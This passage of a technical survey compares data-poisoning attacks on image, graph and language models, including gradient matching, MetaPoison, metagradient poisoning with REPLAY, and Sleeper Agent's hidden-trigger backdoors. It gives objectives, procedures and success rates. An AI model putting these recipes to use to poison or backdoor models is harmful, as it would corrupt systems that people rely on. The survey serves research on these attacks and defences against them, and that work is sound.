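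Zhu and colleagues tested this with 18 surrogates of six architectures. They also used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, to get many slightly different networks without training more. The victim fine-tuned the last layer on 500 images, including five poisoned images of ships, and the targets were 50 images of frogs. Feature collision did not exceed 50% success against any victim, while the polytope attack approached or exceeded 50% against most of them. Zhu and colleagues call a victim grey-box if it shares an architecture with one of the surrogates, so their grey-box attacker has a list of candidate architectures that includes the right one.

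When the victim retrained every layer, success fell to almost zero. It was exactly zero against ResNet50, even though ResNet50 was one of the surrogates. Surrounding the target at several layers of the network, instead of only the last, raised success above 60% against every architecture used as a surrogate. The poison was still very hard to transfer to GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from those of the surrogates.

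The attack is also slow, and the optimisation has no reason to continue once the target is just inside the polytope, where a slightly different network can easily leave it outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, solved both problems by fixing every coefficient at 1/k:

minimise Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

Setting the coefficients equal pulls the target towards the middle of the polytope, because only the average of the poisons has to match the target. Ordinary feature collision requires each poison to match it, so Zhu and colleagues are not quite right to describe equal coefficients that way.

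The change also removes the search for coefficients, which had taken about 15 of the 17 GPU-hours needed to make five poisoned images. Aghakhani and colleagues report a success rate 26.75% higher than the original attack's when the victim fine-tunes all layers, at twelve times the speed. With a frozen extractor, they also used several photographs of the same object as targets and reached 49.56% success on other photographs of it, which reduces the need to know the exact test image. The victims still started from pretrained networks, and Aghakhani and colleagues assume in their main tests that the attacker has the pretraining data.

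### MetaPoison

Huang and colleagues returned to the two-level problem. Instead of differentiating through a long training run of one surrogate, MetaPoison uses two steps and many surrogates:

w₁ = w₀ − η∇L(D ∪ P, w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − η∇L(D ∪ P, w₁)

P ← P − γ∇ₚA(w₂)

Here A(w) is the loss on the target with the attacker's wrong label, and γ is the attacker's step size for updating the poison. The attacker simulates two training steps, computes how the poison changes that loss, and adjusts the poison to lower it.

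The attack looks ahead only two steps in a training run of many thousands. A longer calculation would describe one particular run more exactly, but the victim's run will differ. Huang and colleagues argue that most of the useful derivative comes from the first few steps, and that a short look-ahead also keeps the poison from overfitting to one sequence of random choices.

MetaPoison trains 24 surrogates to different stages and averages the derivative over all of them. The surrogates range from a fresh network to one that has completed 23 epochs. After each change to the poison, every surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean data, and any that reaches the last epoch starts again with new random weights. The poison therefore has to work at many stages of training and for many initialisations.

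With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded against 40–90% of victim models trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. It made ResNet-20 classify the target bird as a dog 72% of the time. Each success rate was measured on ten targets, with six victim models per target. Huang and colleagues also changed the victim's learning rate, batch size, regularisation and augmentation, which lowered the success rate somewhat.

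The poison also transferred between architectures, though unevenly. Poison made on ResNet-20 worked more than 70% of the time on the other two networks, but poison made on VGG-13 did much worse on ResNet-20. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because VGG-13 lacks batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network and may keep the poison from fitting one surrogate too closely. In 2020 they also tested a commercial training service that hid its architecture, and poison made on ResNet-20 succeeded more than 15% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

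Making 500 poisoned images this way took about six GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the same method would need over 500 GPU-days for ImageNet, which has more than a million images.

### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues avoid simulating training altogether. An attacker who could add the bird photograph to the training set with the label "dog" would teach the victim model the mistake directly. Their clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can alter real dog photographs so that they push the weights in the same direction as the mislabelled bird would.

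Let g_adv be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and gₚ the average gradient of the loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels. Both are taken with respect to the weights. The attack minimises one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

B(P) = 1 − (g_adv · gₚ) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖gₚ‖)

B is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

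Suppose the victim takes an ordinary training step, w → w − ηg, where g is the gradient on a batch of training images. For a small step, the loss on the target becomes approximately

A(w − ηg) ≈ A(w) − η(g · g_adv)

If g · g_adv is positive, the step that lowers the victim's training loss also lowers the attacker's loss, and the model becomes more likely to classify the bird as a dog. The bird is not in the training set, and every label in the set is correct.

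The approximation only holds for small steps. If the gradient of A changes by at most C per unit of distance in the weights, then

A(w − ηg) ≤ A(w) − η(g · g_adv) + (C/2)η²‖g‖²

and the attacker's loss is certain to fall as long as

η < 2 cos(g, g_adv) ‖g_adv‖ / (C‖g‖)

Geiping and colleagues state a condition of this kind but invert the ratio of the two lengths. The permitted learning rate should fall as the training gradient gets longer, because a longer gradient makes it easier to overshoot. They also show that if the alignment lasts for the rest of training, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero, so the victim settles at a stationary point of that loss.

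The batch also contains clean images, which usually raise the attacker's loss. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_adv = (3, 4) and gₚ = (4, 3), so that their cosine is 0.96. The clean images have the gradient (−0.1, 0.05), and 1% of the batch is poison. At a learning rate of 0.1, the poison changes the attacker's loss by −0.1 × 0.01 × 24 = −0.024, and the clean images change it by −0.1 × 0.99 × (−0.1), or about +0.010. The attacker's loss therefore still falls, though it would rise if the clean gradient were three times as long. So a 1% share of poison can be enough if the clean images' gradients are small or largely cancel out, while the poisoned images' gradients all point the same way.

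Gradient matching is related to feature collision. The last layer's gradient is the model's error multiplied by the features, so matching gradients in that layer alone would mostly mean matching features. But gradient matching covers the weights of every layer, including the early ones, which had made Shafahi and colleagues' attack fail by separating the poison from the target.

To make the poison, the attacker:

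1. trains or downloads one clean network, and keeps its weights fixed;
2. picks training images from the class that the target should be given, and adds small random changes to them;
3. adjusts the changes over 250 steps to reduce B, with a fresh random crop or reflection of each image at every step;
4. repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the poison with the lowest B.

Each step uses only the poisoned images and the target, so the attacker does not need the rest of the victim's training data once they have a trained network.

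The derivation has a gap because the gradients must stay aligned throughout the victim's training, but the attacker aligns them at only one set of weights. With unlimited pixel changes, the attacker could turn every poison into a copy of the target, and the gradients would align at any weights. Under a tight limit, this alignment is not guaranteed. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment while training a ResNet-18 from scratch. With poison in the data, it stayed positive in every epoch, but without poison it became negative after the early part of training.

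Their test of data augmentation shows how much it can help an attacker to know one fact about the victim's training procedure. With ε = 16 and 1% poison, the attack always succeeded when the victim did not use augmentation. When the victim used augmentation and the attacker had not allowed for it, the success rate dropped to 32.5%. Including random crops and reflections while making the poison raised it to 91.25%. The attacker needed to know only the kind of augmentation, not the victim's actual crops.

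Geiping and colleagues also compared objectives while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Against ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, the Bullseye objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. MetaPoison, run with its own full procedure, reached 42.5%. The differences were much smaller on a six-layer network with ε = 32, where the Bullseye objective succeeded 78.75% of the time and gradient matching 86.25%. On ImageNet, an attacker who altered 0.05% of the images, with ε = 8, succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18, and making the poison took less than four GPU-hours.

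### Sleeper Agent

Gradient matching as described so far works for one known image. A backdoor has to work for any image that carries the trigger, including images the attacker has never seen. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, replaced the single target with an average over many images of the source class, say dogs, each with a small colourful patch added:

A(w) = average of ℓ(dog image + patch, "cat"; w)

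The attacker then alters cat photographs so that their training gradient matches the gradient of this average. The patch never appears in the training data.

Souri and colleagues added two steps. They poison the images with the largest training gradients, since these change the weights most, and they retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while making the poison. Without this retraining, the attacker would fit the poison to a network that has only seen clean data, whereas the victim's network learns from the poison throughout training. Together, the two steps raised the success rate by more than 250%.

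In one test, the attacker knew the architecture but not the initial weights, and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with ε = 16. The backdoor worked on 85.3% of patched images for ResNet-18, 75.2% for VGG11 and 72.9% for MobileNetV2, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. On ResNet-18, the success rate rose from 24.7% with 50 poisoned images to 49.8% with 100 and 72.5% with 250. Souri and colleagues report that the attack also works when the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training hyperparameters, and makes the poison using a different network or an ensemble.

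### Zheng and Li's experiment

Zheng and Li measured both cases with the same targeted attack. Their method is close to gradient matching, although they derive it differently. They begin with the small change in the weights that would push the model towards the wrong answer, δ = −αg_adv, where α is a small positive number. They then compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the poisoned pixels twice, at w and at w + δ, and move the pixels along

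−[∇ₚL(P, w + δ) − ∇ₚL(P, w)] ≈ α∇ₚ(g_adv · gₚ)

The right-hand side is the direction that increases the dot product of the two gradients fastest. The method therefore increases the same alignment as gradient matching, but without dividing by the gradients' lengths. It saves time by taking the difference between two ordinary gradients instead of computing second derivatives.

Zheng and Li trained the victim models from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 of the 50,000 images poisoned. The targets were images of birds that the attacker wanted labelled "dog". They made the poison using eight surrogate models that shared an architecture, slightly changing pixels and colours and blending in the target at 10% opacity. For each architecture, they chose three targets and retrained the victim ten times per target. The table gives the results when surrogate and victim had the same architecture, and the time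 needed to make the poison on one Titan GPU.

| Architecture | Successes | Seconds per step and surrogate | The same for MetaPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNetBN (six layers) | 29 of 30 | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| VGG-13 | 30 of 30 | 36.4 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-20 | 29 of 30 | 48.1 | 95.4 |

That is 88 of 90, or 97.8%. When the victim had one of the other two architectures, the success rate was about 80%. Zheng and Li's text reports 48 successes out of 60 for poison made on ConvNetBN, 45 for VGG-13 and 53 for ResNet-20, a total of 146 of 180, or 81.1%. The percentages in their results table average 80.0%, or 144 of 180. The difference is too small to matter. They also call the same network VGG-13 in some places and VGG-16 in others, which is another minor inconsistency.

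Not knowing the architecture lowered the attacker's success rate by about 17 percentage points in this experiment. That estimate is less reliable than one might expect from 270 retrainings, because each architecture had only three birds, and repeating the retraining ten times for one bird reveals little about how the attack would work on others. All the attacks also aimed at the same label.

The new method took about half as long as MetaPoison on the two larger networks and 63% as long on the smallest. With only 50 poisoned images the difference was smaller, at 30.1 seconds against MetaPoison's 48.6 on ResNet-20. These times are for one step on one surrogate, so the total also depends on the number of steps and surrogates. With eight ResNet-20 surrogates, a single step takes nearly six and a half minutes. Zheng and Li compared their attack with feature collision, the convex polytope and MetaPoison,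 but not with gradient matching, the most similar attack.

They ran two further tests. In one, they altered airplane images so that the model would give another airplane any wrong label. Poison made on ConvNetBN succeeded in 96.7% of retrainings across all three architectures, a higher rate than in the main experiment, presumably because any wrong answer counted. In the other, they attacked a small network that classified internet traffic by application, from packets converted into 28 × 28 grey images. On average, the network mislabelled between 8.3 and 10 of the ten targets in each class. Each pixel stood for one byte and could change by up to 30% of the pixel range, so it's unclear whether packets altered this much would still work.

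### Results under standard conditions

Each of these papers used its own networks, pixel limits, targets and training settings. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark that holds these fixed. They found that poisoning attacks are highly sensitive to the test setup and that existing methods may not work in realistic conditions.

Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on this benchmark and compared their results with the published ones. The victim models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and ε = 8, and each result covers 100 fixed combinations of target and poison. In every row but the last, the attacker used ResNet-18 to make the poison.

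| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, one surrogate | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, four surrogates | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Gradient matching, two surrogates of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Feature collision and the convex polytope attack, which were designed for fine-tuning, almost never worked. Gradient matching did far better, succeeding 45% of the time against a known architecture, but that is half the 90% that Geiping and colleagues had measured. The limit on pixel changes was half as large as theirs, which probably explains much of the drop, though the targets also differed.

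The VGG11 column shows how much less effective an attack can be when the architecture is unknown. Poison made on ResNet-18 worked almost as well on MobileNetV2 as on ResNet-18 itself, but hardly at all on VGG11, and using three more ResNet-18 surrogates did not help. Adding VGG11 to the surrogates raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%. An attacker who can narrow the architecture down to a few candidates may therefore not need to know which one is right. But if none of the candidates is from the victim's family of networks, the attack can lose most of its effect, a much bigger loss than Zheng and Li found.

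Even the ranking of the attacks depends on the dataset. Aghakhani and colleagues report that on the benchmark's TinyImageNet task, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded against 44% of victims trained from scratch, 12 percentage points more than gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, it had succeeded against fewer than 3%.

### Easy and hard targets

Averages over targets hide another difference. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the training data, architecture and training scheme. They call this white-box, although the victim models started from random weights unknown to the attacker. They used gradient matching to push each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane test images towards each of the nine other classes, with 1% poison and eight victims per attack.

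The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely. In 58.67% of the 900 cases, all eight victims made the mistake. In 17.44%, the hard cases, fewer than 40% of them did. If hard cases were equally common among Zheng and Li's birds, three birds chosen at random would include no hard case 56% of the time. Their 97.8% result could therefore be due in good part to which birds they chose.

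Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which targets are hard without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and scored each image by how often the models classified it correctly across all runs and epochs. Gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time for the 50 airplanes with the highest scores and 93.83% for the 50 with the lowest. Part of this gap is trivial, because a clean model already misclassifies some of the low-scoring images. But a gap remained among airplanes that the finished clean model classified correctly with over 98% confidence, so the score predicted difficulty that the finished model's confidence did not reflect. When the attack aimed for the label "bird", it succeeded 46.8% of the time for a group of these airplanes with an average score of 0.996 and 90.5% for a group with an average of 0.925.

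The score distinguishes the easiest and hardest targets better than it ranks those in between. Across 200 randomly chosen airplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, and on TinyImageNet it did not predict success consistently. Where it does predict success, adding more poison makes up little of the difference between easy and hard targets. In one test, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on the ten hardest CIFAR-10 targets from 64% to 73%, while attacks on the ten easiest still succeeded 70% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

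## Attacks that differentiate through the whole training run

Gradient matching fits the poison to one fixed set of weights, and MetaPoison differentiates through only two training steps. An attacker who can rerun the victim's training algorithm can instead calculate an exact metagradient for the whole run, without assuming a convex loss.

Differentiating through the whole training run of a deep network used to take far too much memory. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs much less, and used it for indiscriminate poisoning. The attacker has the victim's training data, architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters, and lacks only the random seed, so most definitions would call the attack white-box. The paper also tested the poison on a training procedure that differed from the attacker's copy, and in that test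 the attack is grey-box.

### REPLAY

Let s(t) be everything the training program keeps after step t, which is the weights and any running averages that the optimiser uses. Each step computes the next state from the current one and the poison P:

s(t+1) = h(s(t), P)

The poison can influence every step, so the metagradient is a sum with one term per step. The calculation runs backwards from the end of training:

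a(t) = a(t+1) · ∂h(s(t), P)/∂s(t)

metagradient = Σ a(t+1) · ∂h(s(t), P)/∂P

Here a(t) is the derivative of the final loss with respect to the state at step t. In the ridge example with three training steps, the steps contribute −0.046, −0.104 and −0.224 to dw/dx, which add up to the earlier −0.373 apart from rounding. The first step contributes least because each later step shrinks its effect by about half. To calculate these contributions, the attacker needs the slope at each step (0, 0.2 and 0.296).

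To differentiate through the training of a deep network, the attacker needs thousands of past states in reverse order, each containing millions of weights. Standard software for computing derivatives also stores the intermediate results of every operation, which Engstrom and colleagues say would take terabytes even for a small model trained on handwritten digits. Back-gradient optimisation avoids storing past states, but it is inexact for ordinary gradient descent. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others by training forwards again from those.

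Suppose a training run passes through 1,000 states, numbered 0 to 999, and the attacker divides it into tenths:

1. The attacker trains the model and saves only states 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. They restart from state 900 and save states 900, 910, 920 and so on up to 990.
3. They restart from state 990 and save all ten states from 990 to 999.
4. They differentiate backwards through these ten states and delete them.
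5. They restart from state 980 to recover the previous ten, and continue in this way back to state 0.

The attacker never stores more than 30 states at once, but the forward training takes 2,700 steps instead of the 999 in an ordinary run. In general, dividing a run of T steps into k parts at each level requires storing about k·logₖ(T) states and doing about logₖ(T) extra training runs. The backward calculation adds more computation, because differentiating an update that already contains a gradient takes two to three times as much work as an ordinary backward pass.

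The recomputed states must match the originals, so the attacker fixes the data order, the random crops and every other random choice within each metagradient calculation. These choices can change from one calculation to the next.

REPLAY is a general tool, and most of its uses so far are benign. Engstrom and colleagues used it to choose better training data for a two-billion-parameter language model, and *GUILD* (2026) uses it to work out how much each recorded demonstration helps a robot. The poisoning experiment used a much smaller network than that language model.

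### Metasmoothness

An exact derivative is not always useful. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, but an attacker has to change the poison by a definite amount. If the final loss rises and falls sharply as the poison changes, the derivative at one point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away.

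Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if this slope changes only gradually. To measure metasmoothness, they choose a random direction in which to alter 1,000 training images and train the model three times: on the original images, on images moved a short distance in that direction, and on images moved twice as far. For each weight, they check whether the second move changed it in the same direction as the first. Agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1, and weights that changed more overall count for more.

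Suppose a model has two weights. One rises by 0.2 and then by another 0.1, while the other rises by 0.1 and then falls by 0.3. The first ends 0.3 higher and the second 0.2 lower, so the score is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1.

They used this score to compare versions of ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The network was smoother when it was wider, when it applied batch normalisation before each layer's non-linear function instead of after it, and when its final output was scaled down. These changes reduced accuracy slightly. Using metagradients increased the loss much more on the smoother versions.

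An attacker who knows the victim's training procedure perfectly still does better to differentiate through a smoother surrogate than through the procedure itself. Exact knowledge is useful mainly as a starting point for building that surrogate.

### Metagradient descent on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images for measuring the harm, and 10,000 test images that the attacker never used. The attacker controlled 1,000 of the training images, a poisoning rate of 2.5%. The attack repeats four steps:

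1. Train a model from new random weights on a newly shuffled training set that includes the current poison. At the start, the poison is simply 1,000 unaltered training images.
2. Measure the model's loss on a random batch of validation images.
3. Use REPLAY to calculate the metagradient g of this loss with respect to the poison.
4. Update the poison with P ← Π(P + η·sign(g)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel moves by the same amount η. The projection Π then sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The attack can also change labels, and the projection then keeps the ten class probabilities valid and summing to one.

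A single metagradient gives the effect of small changes to each of about three million pixel values on the trained model's loss, without a separate training run for each value. The method is called metagradient descent, but a poisoner uses gradient ascent because the aim is to raise the loss.

The poison reduced test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the clean data. The loss of 14.4 percentage points is nearly six times the poisoning rate, whereas earlier attacks on deep networks had struggled to reduce accuracy by more than the share of data they controlled. Gradient Canceling, the strongest earlier attack, reduced accuracy by less than one point when its images also had to have valid pixel values.

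The attacker did not need the victim's random seed. Every step started from new weights and a new data order. Like MetaPoison's many surrogates, this keeps the poison from overfitting to a single run. Engstrom and colleagues also measured accuracy on newly trained models whose random choices had not yet been used to make the poison.

Those models still used the smoothed training procedure, which a real victim would have no reason to adopt. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added the poison to the training set of a standard version of the network, which used a different type of pooling, the usual position for batch normalisation and an unscaled output. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, which was about 70% of the drop in the smoothed models.

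This is good evidence that an attacker does not need an exact copy of the training procedure. But the two versions were similar and trained on the same 39,000 clean images, so the figure does not show what would happen with another family of networks or with substitute data. The attack also set no limit on how far an image could move from its original, and it could alter labels, which clean-label attackers cannot do. The victim's training length is 12 epochs in the text but 18 in the list of hyperparameters.

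### Gradient Canceling

Metagradient descent follows training to wherever it leads. Gradient Canceling, by Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, starts from the destination. The attacker first makes a bad model by corrupting the weights of a good one directly, and then looks for poison that would make training stop at those bad weights w. Training can stop where the gradient is zero, so the poison must cancel the gradient of the clean data:

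g(D; w) + ρ g(P; w) = 0

Here g(D; w) and g(P; w) are the average gradients of the clean and the poisoned examples at w, and ρ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The attacker adjusts the features of the poisoned examples by gradient descent to bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible. The attacker doesn't need to simulate a training run for this part, but must know the architecture, the loss and the clean data.

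Some bad models are out of reach unless the attacker adds enough examples. For logistic regression with two classes, the minimum is easy to derive. Multiply both gradients by w, and call the clean data's part c = w · g(D; w). A poisoned example contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the model's score for the example, counted as positive if it favours the example's label. This contribution can never be lower than about −0.278. An example that the model already gets right with great confidence has almost no gradient, and one close to the boundary has a score near zero, so the strongest contribution comes from m ≈ 1.28. To cancel a positive c, the attacker therefore needs

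ρ ≥ τ = c/0.278 ≈ 3.6c

If c is negative, τ is zero and any amount of poison can be enough, provided the poison may lie anywhere.

A small example from Lu and colleagues illustrates the threshold. It has three training points on a line, with positive labels at −1 and 1 and a negative label at 0. The best-fitting logistic regression ignores position and gives the positive label probability 2/3. Suppose the attacker wants a model with twice these weights, which gives the positive label probability 4/5. Adding two positive points at 0 produces this model, because four of the five labels are then positive. That makes ρ = 2/3, and τ is also about 2/3, so a better choice of points would hardly reduce the number needed.

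Confident bad models are harder to reach by poisoning. Halving all the weights of a logistic regression leaves its answers unchanged but makes it less confident. For one bad model of handwritten digits, halving the weights lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54, and adding 3% poison then reduced accuracy by 44.1 points instead of 23.0. Least-squares regression does not have this limit, because a single point placed far enough away can contribute a gradient of any size.

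For neural networks, the threshold is only a necessary condition, and Lu and colleagues use the two-class formula as a rule of thumb. An attack can do harm without reaching its target. For CIFAR-10, their target was a ResNet-18 that was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean model. Its τ was 1.29, so the attacker would have to add more examples than the clean set contains to reach it. With only 3% added, Gradient Canceling still reduced accuracy by 13.7 points.

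That result looks very different from the drop of less than one point that Engstrom and colleagues measured. They attribute the difference to the fact that they required every pixel value to be valid. Lu and colleagues had tested a similar restriction on MNIST by clipping the poison to the range of the clean data. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. Lu and colleagues added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, while Engstrom and colleagues replaced 2.5% of it.

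| Tested by | Model and data | No clipping | Pixels kept in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | logistic regression, MNIST | 22.8 | 11.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | three-layer network, MNIST | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | convolutional network, MNIST | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.7 | not reported |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | not reported | less than 1 |

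Clipping removed about half of the damage on MNIST, so it probably explains much of the gap on CIFAR-10, but the fall there, from 13.7 to less than 1, is far more than half. The networks and training procedures also differed. Lu and colleagues found that replacing examples instead of adding them made almost no difference on MNIST.

The comparison also favours metagradient descent in one respect, because Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling so that it changed only the images, not their labels. Still, there is good reason to expect Gradient Canceling to be weaker. Training can stop at the bad weights because the gradient there is zero, but a deep network has many such points, and a run from random weights may end at a different one.

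### Poison that changes during training

Both of these attackers finish the poison before the victim starts training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the model's current weights at every step and adds new poison to every batch. This attacker knows the update rule but not the clean images in the batch, so they estimate the gradient of those images from others in the same distribution.

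The method reverses a known privacy attack. In some forms of distributed training, participants send gradients instead of data, and an eavesdropper can try to reconstruct the images that produced them. Bouaziz and colleagues start with a harmful gradient and search for images that would produce a similar one. Their most effective harmful gradient, called "Little is Enough", is the average clean gradient for each weight minus a multiple of the usual variation between examples. Each poisoned gradient then looks fairly ordinary, but together they push the weights in the same direction.

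There may be no image that produces the desired gradient, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical network, and each must be a valid pixel value. Even so, three of four training runs of a small convolutional network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) diverged when valid poisoned images made up 1% of each batch. With 5% poison, the attack also got past a filter that discards unusual gradients.

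The attack did not destroy models trained with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update. With 20% poison, one version of the attack lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 61.2%, and the model took 34 epochs instead of four to reach its best accuracy. An attacker who could send harmful gradients directly reduced the same kind of model to guessing with only a 1% share, so having to send images made the attack much weaker. Victims also lose less accuracy if they keep the best version of the model from earlier in training.

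In the notation for attacker knowledge, this attacker has (D̂, X, f, w), with w updated at every step. The attack can be called grey-box under NIST's definition because the attacker doesn't know the training data, but in practice it is very close to white-box. The attacker also has the unusual ability to correct the poison throughout training, while someone who posts images on the web has to predict the whole run in advance. The result therefore provides little evidence about attacks on a victim who trains in private on a data set collected beforehand. Bouaziz and colleagues leave for future work the case where the attacker estimates the weights with a surrogate model.

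### Metattack

Some attackers cannot change features in small steps. For example, a model might learn to predict the topic of each scientific paper in a citation network from the paper's words and citation links. An attacker can add or remove a link but cannot add a fraction of one. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced an attack for this case, now usually called Metattack.

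The attacker treats the table of links, where 1 means that two papers are linked and 0 that they are not, as if it were a hyperparameter. The attacker trains a surrogate for 100 steps and differentiates through all of them, pretending that the entries can take values between 0 and 1. This gives a metagradient for every pair of papers. For an unlinked pair, it estimates how much a new link would raise the final loss. For a linked pair, the attacker reverses the sign, because the only possible change is to remove the link. The attacker makes the single change with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats until the budget runs out. No paper may lose its last link, and the distribution of the number of links per paper must stay nearly the same.

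This attacker has the data but does not know the victim's model, so the attacker's knowledge is (D, X, f̂, ŵ). The surrogate is a simplified graph network that combines information from a paper's neighbours and their neighbours, with no non-linear layers in between. The topics of 90% of the papers are hidden, even from the attacker. The most effective version of the attack fills in the missing topics with the surrogate's predictions and maximises the loss on those predicted topics.

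Zügner and Günnemann tested the poison on three models. On Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers, they changed 5% of the links, about 400. This raised the error of a standard graph convolutional network from 16.6% to 24.5%. Randomly removing links between papers on the same topic and adding links between papers on different topics raised it only to 18.0%, even though that attacker knew every true topic. A version of the attack that trained the surrogate but ignored how the links had influenced its weights raised the error only to 17.2%. Most of the damage therefore came from differentiating through training. In another test, weights trained on a heavily poisoned graph did badly even on the clean graph, while weights trained on the clean graph remained accurate on the poisoned one.

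How well the attack transferred depended on the victim and the data. DeepWalk, a method that learns from the links without using the papers' words, went from 5.3% error to 59.0% on a network of political blogs, but its error on another citation network, Citeseer, did not change. Differentiating through more of the surrogate's training did not always make the attack work better on a different victim. When the attacker differentiated through ten steps instead of 100, the graph convolutional network's error on Cora-ML was higher, at 29.7%, while DeepWalk's error on the blogs was only 16.8%.

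The attack was considerably weaker when the attacker saw only part of the graph, and in these tests hiding the data protected the victim more than hiding the model did. With 10% of the links changed, an attacker who saw all of Cora-ML raised the graph convolutional network's error to 34.5%, while one who saw only 30% of the papers raised it to 21.2%. On Citeseer, an attacker with the same restricted view barely changed this model's error.

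Metattack needs memory for every pair of nodes and for the whole training run, which limited it to graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies metagradients to models that predict missing links.

### From images to text

Text has the same difficulty as links, since a word cannot change by a small amount. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, avoid this by training a second language model to write the training text. They use Engstrom and colleagues' method to calculate how the target model's final behaviour would change if each text counted slightly more in training. They then use that number as the text's reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the second model more likely to write texts with high rewards.

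To test how precise this control could be, they tried to draw a picture in a model's weights. The generator rewrote Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on the rewrites for 96 steps. After 200 rounds of updates to the generator, this training moved a 21 × 21 block of GPT-2's weights in directions that formed a QR code a phone could scan. In a smaller version of the experiment, which drew the number 67, the texts still looked like normal rewrites of Wikipedia.

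The method worked when the simulated training used Adam and failed when it used SGD, although Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD. The texts made with SGD failed whether the target was then trained with SGD or Adam. For a single step of SGD, the metagradient is essentially the dot product of two gradients, the same quantity that gradient matching is designed to increase. With Adam it has extra terms, which seem to have been essential here. An attacker who ignores the optimiser could therefore lose much of the benefit of an exact metagradient, though the experiment does not isolate the effect of guessing the target's optimiser wrongly, because the SGD texts failed even when the optimisers matched.

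Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the method for subtle data poisoning. Their experiments gave the generator much more control than a poisoner would normally have. The simulated training used the target's starting weights, and the generator wrote the entire training set, a poisoning rate of 100%.

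## Knowing the hyperparameters and how they are chosen

Most of the attackers discussed so far either knew the victim's hyperparameters or chose their own and accepted the resulting error. In practice, an attacker may know the values, only the procedure that selects them, or neither.

An attacker may know the hyperparameter values because the victim published them, or may infer some of them from an earlier model. In federated learning, many devices train one shared model and a central server combines their updates. The server sends the hyperparameters to every participant, including any malicious ones.

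Suppose the attacker knows how the road-sign company chooses λ, rather than the value itself. The company tries several values and keeps the one with the lowest error on photographs that its own staff have checked. The chosen value depends on the training data, so the poison can change it.

An attacker who knows neither the hyperparameters nor how they are chosen can assume common defaults, though these are more reliable for some settings than for others. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, compared the settings in 15 papers on backdoor attacks. Most used two epochs per round and a momentum of 0.9 (momentum carries part of each training step into the next). But learning rates for honest participants ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 and above. These settings come from research papers, and companies may use different ones.

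A hyperparameter can strongly affect an attack even when knowing its value barely helps the attacker. Strong regularisation, for example, may halve the damage whether or not the attacker knows about it. Knowing the value helps only if it changes which poison the attacker chooses. In the ridge example with a limited range, the best position was the same for every λ, so knowing λ would not have helped.

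### How each setting changes the pull of a poisoned example

With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², one step of plain gradient descent on a batch of B examples is

w → w − η[(1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ + λw]

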